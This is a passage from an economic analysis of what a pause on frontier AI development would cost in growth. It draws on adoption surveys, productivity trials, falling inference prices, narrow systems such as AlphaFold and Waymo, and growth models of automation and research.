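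A firm counts as a user if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, even for a single email, so none of these numbers can serve as d in the formula. Korinek and colleagues set d at 0.10, a little over half the share of firms that use AI.

The trend in adoption is hard to read because the Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025. The survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Firms have also forecast their own use of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use it within six months, and actual use at the end of June matched that.

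Firms' current plans imply that the share using AI will rise by about three percentage points every six months. At that pace, roughly 40 percent of firms would use AI at the start of 2030. For d to reach 0.40 as well, those firms would have to use AI for a far larger part of their work than they do now.

### What trials have found

Trials give the best evidence on a. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) reviewed them for a US Senate committee.

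| Who took part | Effect of using AI |
|---|---|
| 5,179 customer support agents | 14 percent more issues resolved an hour; about 34 percent more for novices |
| Software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company | About 26 percent more tasks completed |
| 453 college-educated workers doing writing tasks | About 40 percent less time, 18 percent higher quality |
| 137 law students doing six legal tasks | 50 to 130 percent higher productivity on five of them |
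| 16 experienced open-source programmers | 19 percent more time |

The effects range from about −0.17 log points for the programmers to 0.83 for the best of the legal tasks, so 0.30 to 0.45 is reasonable for work that suits AI. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent faster, although it had slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own savings. They were using the tools of early 2025, and most of the trials used models that are now far behind the frontier. Existing models should do better on the same tasks, and that additional gain would survive a pause.

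The legal trials help show which gains depend on stronger models. Law students who used GPT-4 in 2023 worked much faster, but the quality of their reasoning improved only modestly and inconsistently. The trial in the table, published in 2026, tested two newer tools. A reasoning model made the students' analysis deeper and more rigorous, and a tool that looked up legal sources before answering reduced the number of invented citations. A frontier pause would stop developers from training a stronger reasoning model, but they could still connect existing models to better sources.

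Employers can also get more from a model by training staff to use it and reorganising work around it. In one trial, people given a short overview of how to use GPT did better than those who only had access to it. At the National Bank of Slovakia, researchers found that the workers who gained most from AI were often not doing the tasks that suited it best. They simulated moving people to better-matched tasks and estimated that total output could rise by more than 7 percent with the same staff and software.

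Gains across whole firms have been much smaller. Surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024 found average time savings of 2.8 percent and no measurable effect on pay or employment. This is compatible with the trials: if AI saves about 30 percent of the time on a task, workers who saved 2.8 percent overall used it for a little under a tenth of their work. Another experiment, with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, found that those who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email but no less time in meetings. Workers could change how they handled their own email, but they would have needed their colleagues' agreement to cut meetings.

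A study of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent. Medium and large firms got most of the benefit, and the effect on small firms was too small to detect. Firms that spent more on software and staff training gained more. A pause would not restrict either kind of spending, so firms could still close much of the gap between AI's results in trials and its results in business.

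### Lessons from electric motors and tractors

American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the switch was not complete until the 1940s. Rinehart, following the economic historian Paul David, attributes much of the delay to factory design. Manufacturers had arranged their machines around a large central engine that drove them through belts, and the biggest gains came only after firms learned to lay out production differently. If AI follows the same course, most of the gains from the models of 2026 will arrive in the 2030s and 2040s, even if nobody builds better models.

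The history of the tractor is less favourable to a pause. Farmers in the Wheat Belt of Kansas and the Dakotas took up tractors in the 1920s, but farmers in the Corn Belt took another two decades to adopt them widely. Daniel Gross, an economist whom Rinehart quotes, explains that early tractors suited only narrow uses and spread widely only after engineers made them more general. If engineers had stopped improving tractors in 1925, many Corn Belt farmers might have kept using horses for much longer.

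Whether a long lag between invention and use means that the existing version of a technology holds decades of unused value depends on why people are waiting. A hospital that has not connected an AI model to its patient records is like a factory that still has its belts, and a stronger model would not help until someone connected it. A law firm that gave up on AI because the model invented cases is more like a farmer waiting for a better tractor. Fine-tuning and better software around the model might solve the firm's problem, and a frontier pause would permit both. If they did not, the firm would have to wait until the pause ended.

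Korinek and colleagues chose adoption rates for 2030 below the recent pace for language models, partly because earlier technologies spread much more slowly. If AI spread as slowly as electricity did, d would stay far below 0.40 in 2030 with or without a pause. Existing models would still have most of their gains ahead of them after the pause.

### Falling prices

AI is quickly getting cheaper to run. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for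 0.04 cents a question.

In the formula, cheaper AI raises a, and raises it more when running the model makes up more of a task's cost. If a job costs $100 without AI and $70 with it, the saving is about 0.36 log points. If $10 of the $70 pays for the AI and the rest pays a person to check and correct the work, a 13-fold cut in the AI's price brings the total to about $61 and raises a to 0.50. If $1 of the $70 pays for the AI, the same cut raises a by only about 0.01. Falling prices therefore matter most for agents that run for hours with little supervision. They also make it worthwhile to use AI on low-value jobs where it previously cost too much, which raises d.

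Two readers of Roodman and Bye's summary raised objections along these lines. One pointed out that open-ended work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. The other noted that investors have subsidised AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may not reflect better technology. A pause could raise or lower these subsidies. Companies would save the cost of training ever larger models, but investors might be less willing to fund the companies without the prospect of a much stronger product.

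Wider use of existing models depends on having enough chips to run them, as well as on price. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power. Its upper estimate of the number of agents that could soon exist is nearly 2 billion, if they all run on cheap models (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Even a much smaller number would be enough for existing agents to spread widely, if firms had work that the agents could do reliably.

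It is less clear how much of the price decline would continue under a pause. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. The rest came from cheaper hardware and competition, and a frontier pause need not interfere with either.

The price of a capability also falls more slowly as the capability ages. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Under a pause, no new levels would appear, so after two years every capability would be in the slower phase. Even at 4.7-fold a year, a task becomes about 100 times cheaper in three years.

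The price cuts also usually arrive with new models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, observes that frontier models both outperform older ones and become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. OpenAI got the 725-fold saving from a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than from running o3 more efficiently. Developers could keep training cheaper models of equal ability under a rule that banned only models stronger than today's best, but might not be able to under a rule that stopped all large training runs. In that case, more of the saving would have to come from hardware and from running old models more efficiently.

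### Whether cheap models could keep catching up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models even without a pause. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on computing grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on each model. Better chips and algorithms help both. The leader pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in computing improves its model by less, so the gap in how well the two models predict text eventually shrinks.

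According to *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, better algorithms double the effective computing a developer gets for its money about every eight months, and better hardware doubles it about every two years. Together they give a developer with a fixed budget about four times as much effective computing each year. A pause would make it easier for small developers to catch up because the best model would stop improving. If today's best model needed a thousand times as much computing as a small developer can afford, fourfold annual gains would close the gap in five years.

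Recent experience suggests it could happen sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Anybody can download, adapt and run an open, or open-weight, model without paying its developer. If the lag stayed the same under a pause, businesses could run a model close to today's best on their own machines by the end of 2027.

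The lag might not stay the same, because developers often train cheap models on answers generated by stronger ones, a method called distillation. A critic can therefore object that cheap models improve largely because frontier models do, and that a pause would slow both.

The objection has some force, but it does not apply equally to all progress in cheap models. During a pause, developers could still use distillation to transfer the abilities of today's best models to smaller ones, but they would have no stronger model to learn from next. By the time an open model matches last year's frontier, its developer can usually learn from a model a year ahead of that. Under a pause, the model they learned from would be no better than the one they were trying to match. Small models usually lose some ability in the copying, so they might level off a little below today's frontier unless developers found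 other ways to improve them. It is unclear how much of the 13-fold annual fall in prices depends on distillation.

Algorithms raise a similar problem. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the "meek models" paper, acknowledges that frontier companies may keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else's progress. It argues that small developers would still catch up in the long run if the field kept sharing some improvements. But a delay of several years would matter a great deal during a pause of five or ten years.

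Fogelson and colleagues also show that whether cheap models catch up depends on what people want from them. If a measure of performance has a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, all developers eventually get close to it, so the gap between them closes. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with computing, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can beat any human player, so extra strength is worthless to someone who only wants to beat humans, but the strongest programs can keep getting better at beating one another.

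The length of task that an agent can finish has no obvious ceiling. If a task consists of independent steps and the agent fails on a fraction ε of them, it has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps without a failure. That is about 69 steps for an agent that gets 99 percent of them right, and about 139 for one that gets 99.5 percent right. The second agent would score only half a point higher on a test with a ceiling, but a company could hand it projects about twice as long.

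A pause on frontier systems would put at risk the gains that depend on stronger models. Answering routine letters or checking invoices only requires a model that is good enough, and existing models would soon do that work at very low cost. But a firm that wants an agent to run a month-long engineering project would benefit from every further improvement in reliability. Better software around existing models would provide some of that improvement, while the rest would need stronger models, which a pause would rule out.

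Cheap copies of today's best models would also make dangerous abilities more widely available. Fogelson and colleagues note that if a model becomes dangerous once it passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, many small developers may eventually build models that pass it. The MIT brief concludes that limits on computing may not be enough and that governments may also need to regulate data, algorithms and new research. Such rules would slow the fall in prices and the spread of open models, so a pause that included them would keep less of AI's value than one that restricted only the largest training runs.

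## What narrow systems can add to growth

Some supporters of a slowdown expect specialised systems to supply more of what people want from AI than today's general models do. Aguirre points to AlphaFold as a highly capable narrow system, and Millidge hopes a slowdown would lead AI companies to move their money into fields such as biology. Protein-structure prediction, weather forecasting and driverless taxis have been in use long enough to show results. A system can succeed scientifically before it improves many lives, and can improve many lives without adding much to GDP, so each kind of result needs its own evidence.

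### Protein structures and the drugs built on them

A protein's shape determines what it does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Working out one shape in a laboratory takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Biologists had worked out about 130,000 distinct structures this way since the 1970s. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the protein's sequence almost as accurately as an experiment. Its free database now contains predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

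Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on research by comparing proteins that already had a laboratory structure with those that did not. Only 8 percent of about 570,000 well-documented proteins had one before AlphaFold, so biologists learned far more from the predictions about the other 92 percent. Papers on those proteins increased by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on proteins with existing structures. By 2024 the difference was more than 35 percent, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study. Early-stage drug research showed no such shift in the first three years, though the data are noisy. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists must learn what the newly mapped proteins do before drug companies can target them.

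Laboratories also solve about as many protein structures by experiment as they did before. Biologists use predicted structures as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data, which helps them explore unfamiliar proteins. But they still pay for the experiments, and cutting that expense would have shown up most directly in productivity figures.

In *AI in Science*, a study supported by Google DeepMind, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found larger effects. They estimated that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures. The total number of structures could still be flat if productive scientists adopted the tool first, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that they did. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching researchers with similar records. They estimated a much smaller increase in publications, 2.5 percent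 per researcher. Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, describes the effects on patents, clinical articles and disease research as moderate and mixed.

Predicting a structure is only an early step towards a medicine. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, lists toxicity, solubility, clinical testing and regulatory approval among the remaining bottlenecks. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). If five of those 15 years come before the first trial in people, and AI makes that early work ten times faster, the project still takes 10.5 years.

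Most of the money goes on drugs that fail, so a better success rate would matter more than a faster start. The table gives general pass rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The last column comes from ProMarket's summary of a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules.

| Trial phase | Main question | All drugs that move on | AI-discovered drugs that move on |
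|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% | 80 to 90% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | About 33% | About 40% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25 to 30% | No record yet |

AI's advantage depends on the success rates it is compared with. Boston Consulting Group compares its molecules with historical success rates of about 50 percent in phase 1 and 40 percent in phase 2. By that comparison, AI does much better in phase 1 and no better in phase 2. IQVIA (2026), a research company, found a 75 percent success rate in phase 1 for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies, only slightly above the FDA's figure. AI may be helping chemists design safer molecules without yet helping them choose which process in the body to target. If so, a biology model would need to predict how diseases respond to treatment, which is much harder than predicting shapes.

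The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, for psoriasis, with a decision due in early 2027, but the head of research at the company that discovered it rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib, for lung scarring, is more clearly AI-discovered because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. Its phase 3 trial began in September 2026, and the main results are due in October 2029. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which Google DeepMind's parent company Alphabet set up to turn this kind of science into medicines, raised $5 billion in November and has not started its first trials.

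Five years after its release, AlphaFold has clearly changed biology, but its benefits to patients and its contribution to GDP are still too small to measure. Its larger economic effects will come in the 2030s at the earliest. A frontier slowdown would not interfere with the work already under way.

### Weather forecasts

AI improved weather forecasting within a few years. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading physics-based system on about 90 percent of the measures in its test and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that system, began using its own AI model daily alongside it in February 2025. That summer, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers.

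Better weather forecasts can help farmers sow at the right time, and better storm warnings can save lives, but little of this is visible in GDP. Most forecasts are free, and national accounts value a government service at what it costs to provide, so a forecast that is both better and cheaper can slightly reduce measured output. The economic gain appears in the output of farms, airlines and power companies, where it is hard to separate from other causes.

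AlphaFold and the weather models both learned from decades of public data. Biologists had deposited protein structures in a shared databank, and weather agencies had compiled detailed records of past conditions. Researchers can also check the answers to both problems. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress on a bottleneck problem "with a clear definition and existing data". Much paid work, such as managing a building site or negotiating a contract, has neither, which limits how far these two successes generalise.

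### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case of a narrow system doing a whole job in a worker's place. By June 2026, cars operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (841 fewer), and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer).

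Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upwards because drivers fail to report about a third of them to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety instead counted only crashes that a person would typically report. Its study, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The two analyses agree, which makes the safety gain fairly convincing on the roads they cover. It may not hold everywhere, since the rate for all reportable crashes was 71 percent lower in Los Angeles but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

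Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. Staff also help the cars remotely when they get stuck. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about four such stops per 100 rides in California in the third quarter. The cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

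These limits remain 17 years after Google began the project. A narrow job can involve many unusual situations, and developers may need years to prepare a system for them.

Driverless cars have contributed very little to the economy so far. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Waymo was earning $355 million a year in February 2026, roughly a thousandth of 1 percent of US GDP. Passengers would otherwise have paid some of that money to human drivers. According to FutureSearch, Waymo's cars were driving 6 million miles a week without a driver by late November. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share was about one mile in every 10,000.

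The formula from the previous section gives an idea of how much driverless vehicles could add if they took over all paid driving. Suppose that paid driving accounts for 2 percent of labour costs and that automation halves its cost, a saving of 0.69 log points. The gain in TFP is

0.60 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.69 ≈ 0.008,

or about 0.8 percent. In an economy the size of the United States, that is worth about $250 billion a year. But it is a level gain, and spread over 20 years it would add only 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. Twenty narrow systems of equal value would add 0.8 points a year over the same period, if developers could find 20 such jobs and automate them as completely.

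This calculation leaves out most of the benefit to people who drive themselves. They would gain free time, which GDP does not count, and fewer of them would get hurt. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimated the economic cost of crashes in 2019 at $340 billion and the total harm, including lost quality of life, at nearly $1.4 trillion. If driverless cars prevented 80 percent of that harm, the benefit would be about $1.1 trillion a year, of which $270 billion would be economic savings. GDP might rise by less than $270 billion, because repairs and hospital treatment after a crash count as output.

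### Specialised training against general training

Developers might get much more from narrow systems if they put more resources into them. Millidge estimates that a company could make a model 10 to 100 times more capable in biology by training it only on that field, with as much computing and data as a frontier model uses. He reasons that training in one field transfers only weakly to others, so much of a general model's training covers things a biologist does not need. He has no experiment to support the estimate, and he does not define the unit of capability, which affects how much the gain would be worth. A model that made a tenth as many errors in predicting toxicity would be worth a great deal to drug companies, but one that proposed ten times as many untested drug targets might mostly add to the backlog of laboratory tests.

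Isomorphic Labs reports that its drug design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, on a difficult test of predicting how drug molecules fit into proteins. This supports Millidge's view that specialised systems still have room to improve. But both systems are specialised, so the result does not show how either would compare with a general model trained on the same budget.

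OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its engineers had built a system with hand-designed strategies for an international programming contest, where it ranked in the 49th percentile under the normal rules. A later general model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard under the same rules without those strategies. The comparison favours o3 because it was newer and had more training. Still, a company that had focused on the specialised strategies would have seen them become obsolete within months.

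In the autumn of 2026, general models also did work that people had expected to need specialists. An engineer, Carter Church, spent six hours using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, as AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). The keeper of an online list of unsolved ciphers said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Nobody had to train a code-breaking model for this, because a general model has already learned the old languages, history and programming that the work draws on.

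The mathematical systems were less purely general. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, by running an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research system, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. In both cases Lean, a narrow program that contains no AI, checked the proof. A developer can also give a general model extensive extra training in mathematics, so these successes do not rule out large gains from specialisation, but they show that a specialist no longer needs to be a separate model.

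Predicting a protein's shape or next week's weather still takes a system trained on the right data, but a general agent can run such a system as a tool. Isomorphic Labs already combines its simulation models with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". The company could keep those agents under a frontier pause, but might lose them under a rule that allowed only narrow systems or tools. If progress in biology increasingly comes from general models, Millidge's plan to hold back general ability while biology advances quickly will be harder to carry out than he expects.

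### Research or broad automation

Even excellent science tools may add less to growth than their supporters hope, because formal research accounts for less of it than people often assume. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the electricity essay, make this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They start from US output per hour of work, which has grown by an average of about 1.9 percent a year since 1988.

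| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per worker | About 0.95 |
| Private research and development (R&D) | 0.2 |
| Public R&D | 0.2 |
| Other TFP growth, such as better management and learning on the job | 0.4 |
| Everything else, such as a better-educated workforce | About 0.15 |

The figure for private R&D comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Governments spend much less on research than companies do, but a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens suggests that public research benefits the rest of the economy more, so Erdil and Barnett give it an equal share. Private and public R&D together contribute 0.4 points out of 1.9, or about 20 percent.

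A policy that kept AI for science but gave up general automation would mainly affect the 20 percent that comes from R&D. If science tools doubled R&D's contribution, growth would rise by 0.4 points a year, and after 20 years the economy would be about 8 percent larger than it would otherwise be. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI adds that much to GDP by 2030.

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all of R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if nobody used it for anything else. They doubt that a narrow system could do this. They listed 14 tasks medical scientists perform and judged that pure reasoning would be enough for only six, including one of the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that AI able to do all of this could also do most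 other jobs. If so, a slowdown that ruled out such AI to protect jobs would also rule out fully automated science. Narrow systems could still speed up particular stages of research, as AlphaFold does.

There are good reasons to think 20 percent is too low. Companies buy more machines partly because inventions make them worth buying, so some of the growth from capital depends on technology. In a standard growth model where capital earns 40 percent of income, each 1 percent increase in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7 percent. R&D would then account for about 35 percent of productivity growth instead of 20. Research also benefits people and companies that did not pay for it, and these spillovers are easy to undercount.

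Erdil and Barnett reply that spillovers would not reverse their conclusion. They calculate that even if R&D caused all growth in TFP, increasing R&D spending by 1 percent would raise output by about 0.3 percent, while increasing all labour by 1 percent would raise it by 0.6 percent. At those rates, doubling R&D would raise output by 23 percent and doubling labour by 52 percent.

Those percentages, however, compare unequal amounts of work. Erdil and Barnett say that the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Doubling research labour would therefore take about a twentieth as many AI workers as doubling all labour. If their rates for R&D spending also apply to research labour, an extra AI worker would add about ten times as much to output in research as in an average job, or four times as much on their own lower estimate of the value of R&D. The advantage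 would shrink as the number of AI researchers grew, and the benefits of research would arrive later. But when a slowdown or a chip shortage limits the supply of capable AI, science could be a good use of it.

Companies might not steer narrow AI toward science on their own. They capture only part of the value of their research, so Erdil and Barnett expect them to earn more by automating ordinary office work. Governments might have to pay for the science that Millidge hopes a pause would encourage.

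Another reply to Erdil and Barnett is that AI will automate research early, because AI researchers are very highly paid, a brilliant researcher can be worth many average ones, and a research system can be useful despite many mistakes if it occasionally produces an excellent idea. This argument applies best to research on AI itself, which needs little laboratory work. It may well be right about unrestricted development, but it does not help Millidge's case, because his rule would ban that research.

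### Health gains outside GDP

People who want AI for science often care more about health than about GDP, and a large gain in health can add little to GDP. NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved 404,000 American lives between 1975 and 2019 and prevented $17.8 trillion in harm, although making and fitting them is a trivial part of the economy. A cheap cure for a common cancer could also save many lives while adding little to GDP, and might even reduce measured health spending.

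This means that Erdil and Barnett's 20 percent is a poor measure of how much a slowdown would harm people. For example, if a cure would save 100,000 lives a year, a slowdown that delayed it by five years would lead to 500,000 more deaths but hardly affect GDP.

Erdil and Barnett think AI would speed up medicine, too, mainly through broad automation. Besides discoveries, medical progress requires people to build laboratories, recruit patients, manufacture drugs and run hospitals. A richer, more automated economy could do more of all this, so a policy that spared biology models but held back general automation might still delay cures. The drug trials offer some support for this argument, since AI has so far helped more with designing molecules than with the later stages.

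Some of the waiting would remain with either kind of AI. The phase 3 trial of rentosertib treats each patient for a year because doctors need to see how the patient's lungs change over that time. More staff and better software could fill the trial sooner, but they could not shorten the year of treatment. A slowdown of a few years would probably make little difference to medicines already in late trials. It would do more harm to treatments whose targets nobody has yet found, especially if finding them takes stronger general models.

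## Why growth theory ties transformative growth to replacing human labour

Specialised systems can change an industry without changing how fast the whole economy grows. The much faster growth that Barnett and other critics of a slowdown expect would come from AI that could replace workers in most jobs. The models behind this prediction rest on the fact that human labour is the one major input an economy cannot produce more of by investing, and they don't require AI to be cleverer than people.

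### Workers that investment can buy

An economy can save part of its output to build more machines, but the machines need people to run them. If capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about a third. Twice as many machines also wear out each year, so replacing them takes a growing share of savings. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going. Lasting growth in output per person has come from technology, which has made workers in rich countries about 2 percent more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution.

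AI that could do a worker's job would remove this limit, because companies could buy more of it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the main models of how this would work. In the simplest one, machines can do all the work, and growth depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year. Suppose every 100 machines can build 25 more each year, after supplying what people consume, and 5 wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 20 percent a year, and output soon grows almost as fast, even if nobody invents anything. If the machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

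How fast this goes depends on what an AI worker costs. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated the most one could cost for output to grow by 30 percent a year without new technology. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, the limit is about $15,000 for a system that does the work of one average American. If it invests two-fifths, as some East Asian countries have done, the limit is about $40,000. These figures ignore depreciation. If chips and machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to invest about twice as much to grow as fast.

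Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips in 2023 and an estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The brain may perform ten times as many operations, in which case an AI worker would have been far too expensive. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The $15,000 figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers only computing. An AI plumber would also need a body, and the industrial robots that Erdil and Besiroglu mention cost around $100,000 each.

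Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept the objection that extra AI workers might only let an economy produce more of the same things, as a larger population does, without making each person much richer. They think explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI could not also speed up research. But they reply that incomes already differ enormously within rich countries, so raising everybody to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

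Land and raw materials could also limit growth, since the supply of land is fixed. Natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which that share stays at 5 percent and machines can do everything else. Each 1 percent of annual technical progress then supports 20 percent annual growth in output, compared with about 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income and labour earns the rest.

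### Ideas that pay for more ideas

If AI can also do research, it adds a second feedback loop. A company has to equip every worker it hires, but it can use the same better design in any number of factories. So if an economy doubles its workers and machines and also has better ideas, its output more than doubles. The extra output pays for more AI research, which produces more ideas.

Ideas get harder to find, which slows this loop. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Economists summarise the balance between the loop and this drag in one number, here called r, which is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent and stays there. A widely used estimate of r for the US economy is about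 one third.

Suppose that AI automates research but people still do all other work. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research, which improves technology by a further third of a percent. The next round adds a ninth of a percent. The rounds add up to

1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 percent,

so automated research makes each improvement half as large again, and the process then runs out. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with a population growing by 1 percent a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. If r were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and growth would explode.

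If AI also automates production, an extra 1 percent of output can buy 1 percent more AI workers and machines in addition to more research. If doubling all workers and machines doubles output, the extra workers and machines raise output by another 1 percent in the next round, and research adds a further r percent. The next round is therefore larger than the last whenever r is above zero. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still accelerates if 1 percent more workers and machines adds as little as 0.68 percent to output.

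| What AI automates | When growth keeps accelerating | Does the economy meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | r is above 1 | No, if r is about 1/3 |
| Production only | Technology keeps improving at a steady rate | Probably, unless land or materials run short |
| Both | r plus the return to workers and machines is above 1 | Yes, by ordinary estimates |

Automating production is thus the more reliable route to transformative growth in these models. The result for research is less certain, partly because r varies widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek derive a value of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, although neither figure accounts for any help from other industries. If AI research depended mainly on its own advances, it could accelerate explosively while people still did most other jobs. Millidge's ban on using AI for AI research is an attempt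 to prevent this.

Automated research could also produce a few years of very fast growth even if r is too low to sustain it. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human ones. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale might lead to earlier development of machines that could automate everything else.

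Some growth theories predict a weaker response. Research may depend on experiments that have to be done one after another, so extra researchers would mostly wait. Companies may also invest less if they expect a rival to make each invention obsolete within months. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They hesitate to go higher partly because the models have never been tested at growth rates this high.

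### What the slowest tasks do to output

The argument so far assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all work. If it can't, the remaining human tasks may limit the gain. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, and better engines would not have prevented it. Economists call such a part a weak link. In an economy, it is a task that stays slow or costly and so limits output, however cheap the other tasks become.

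How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is close to zero, an economy needs its tasks in nearly fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of one task could make output unlimited.

A simple example gives the size of the effect. Suppose that production consists of a large number of equally important tasks, that labour (L) is the only input, and that workers can move to any task. Output is

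Y = (average of y<sup>ρ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where y is the amount of work done on each task. At first the workers spread themselves evenly, so y equals L everywhere and output equals L. Then AI makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task with unlimited y adds nothing to the average and no longer holds output back. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, which now get L/(1 − s) each. Output becomes

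Y = [(1 − s) × (L/(1 − s))<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup> = L × (1 − s)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>.

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 27 | 100 |

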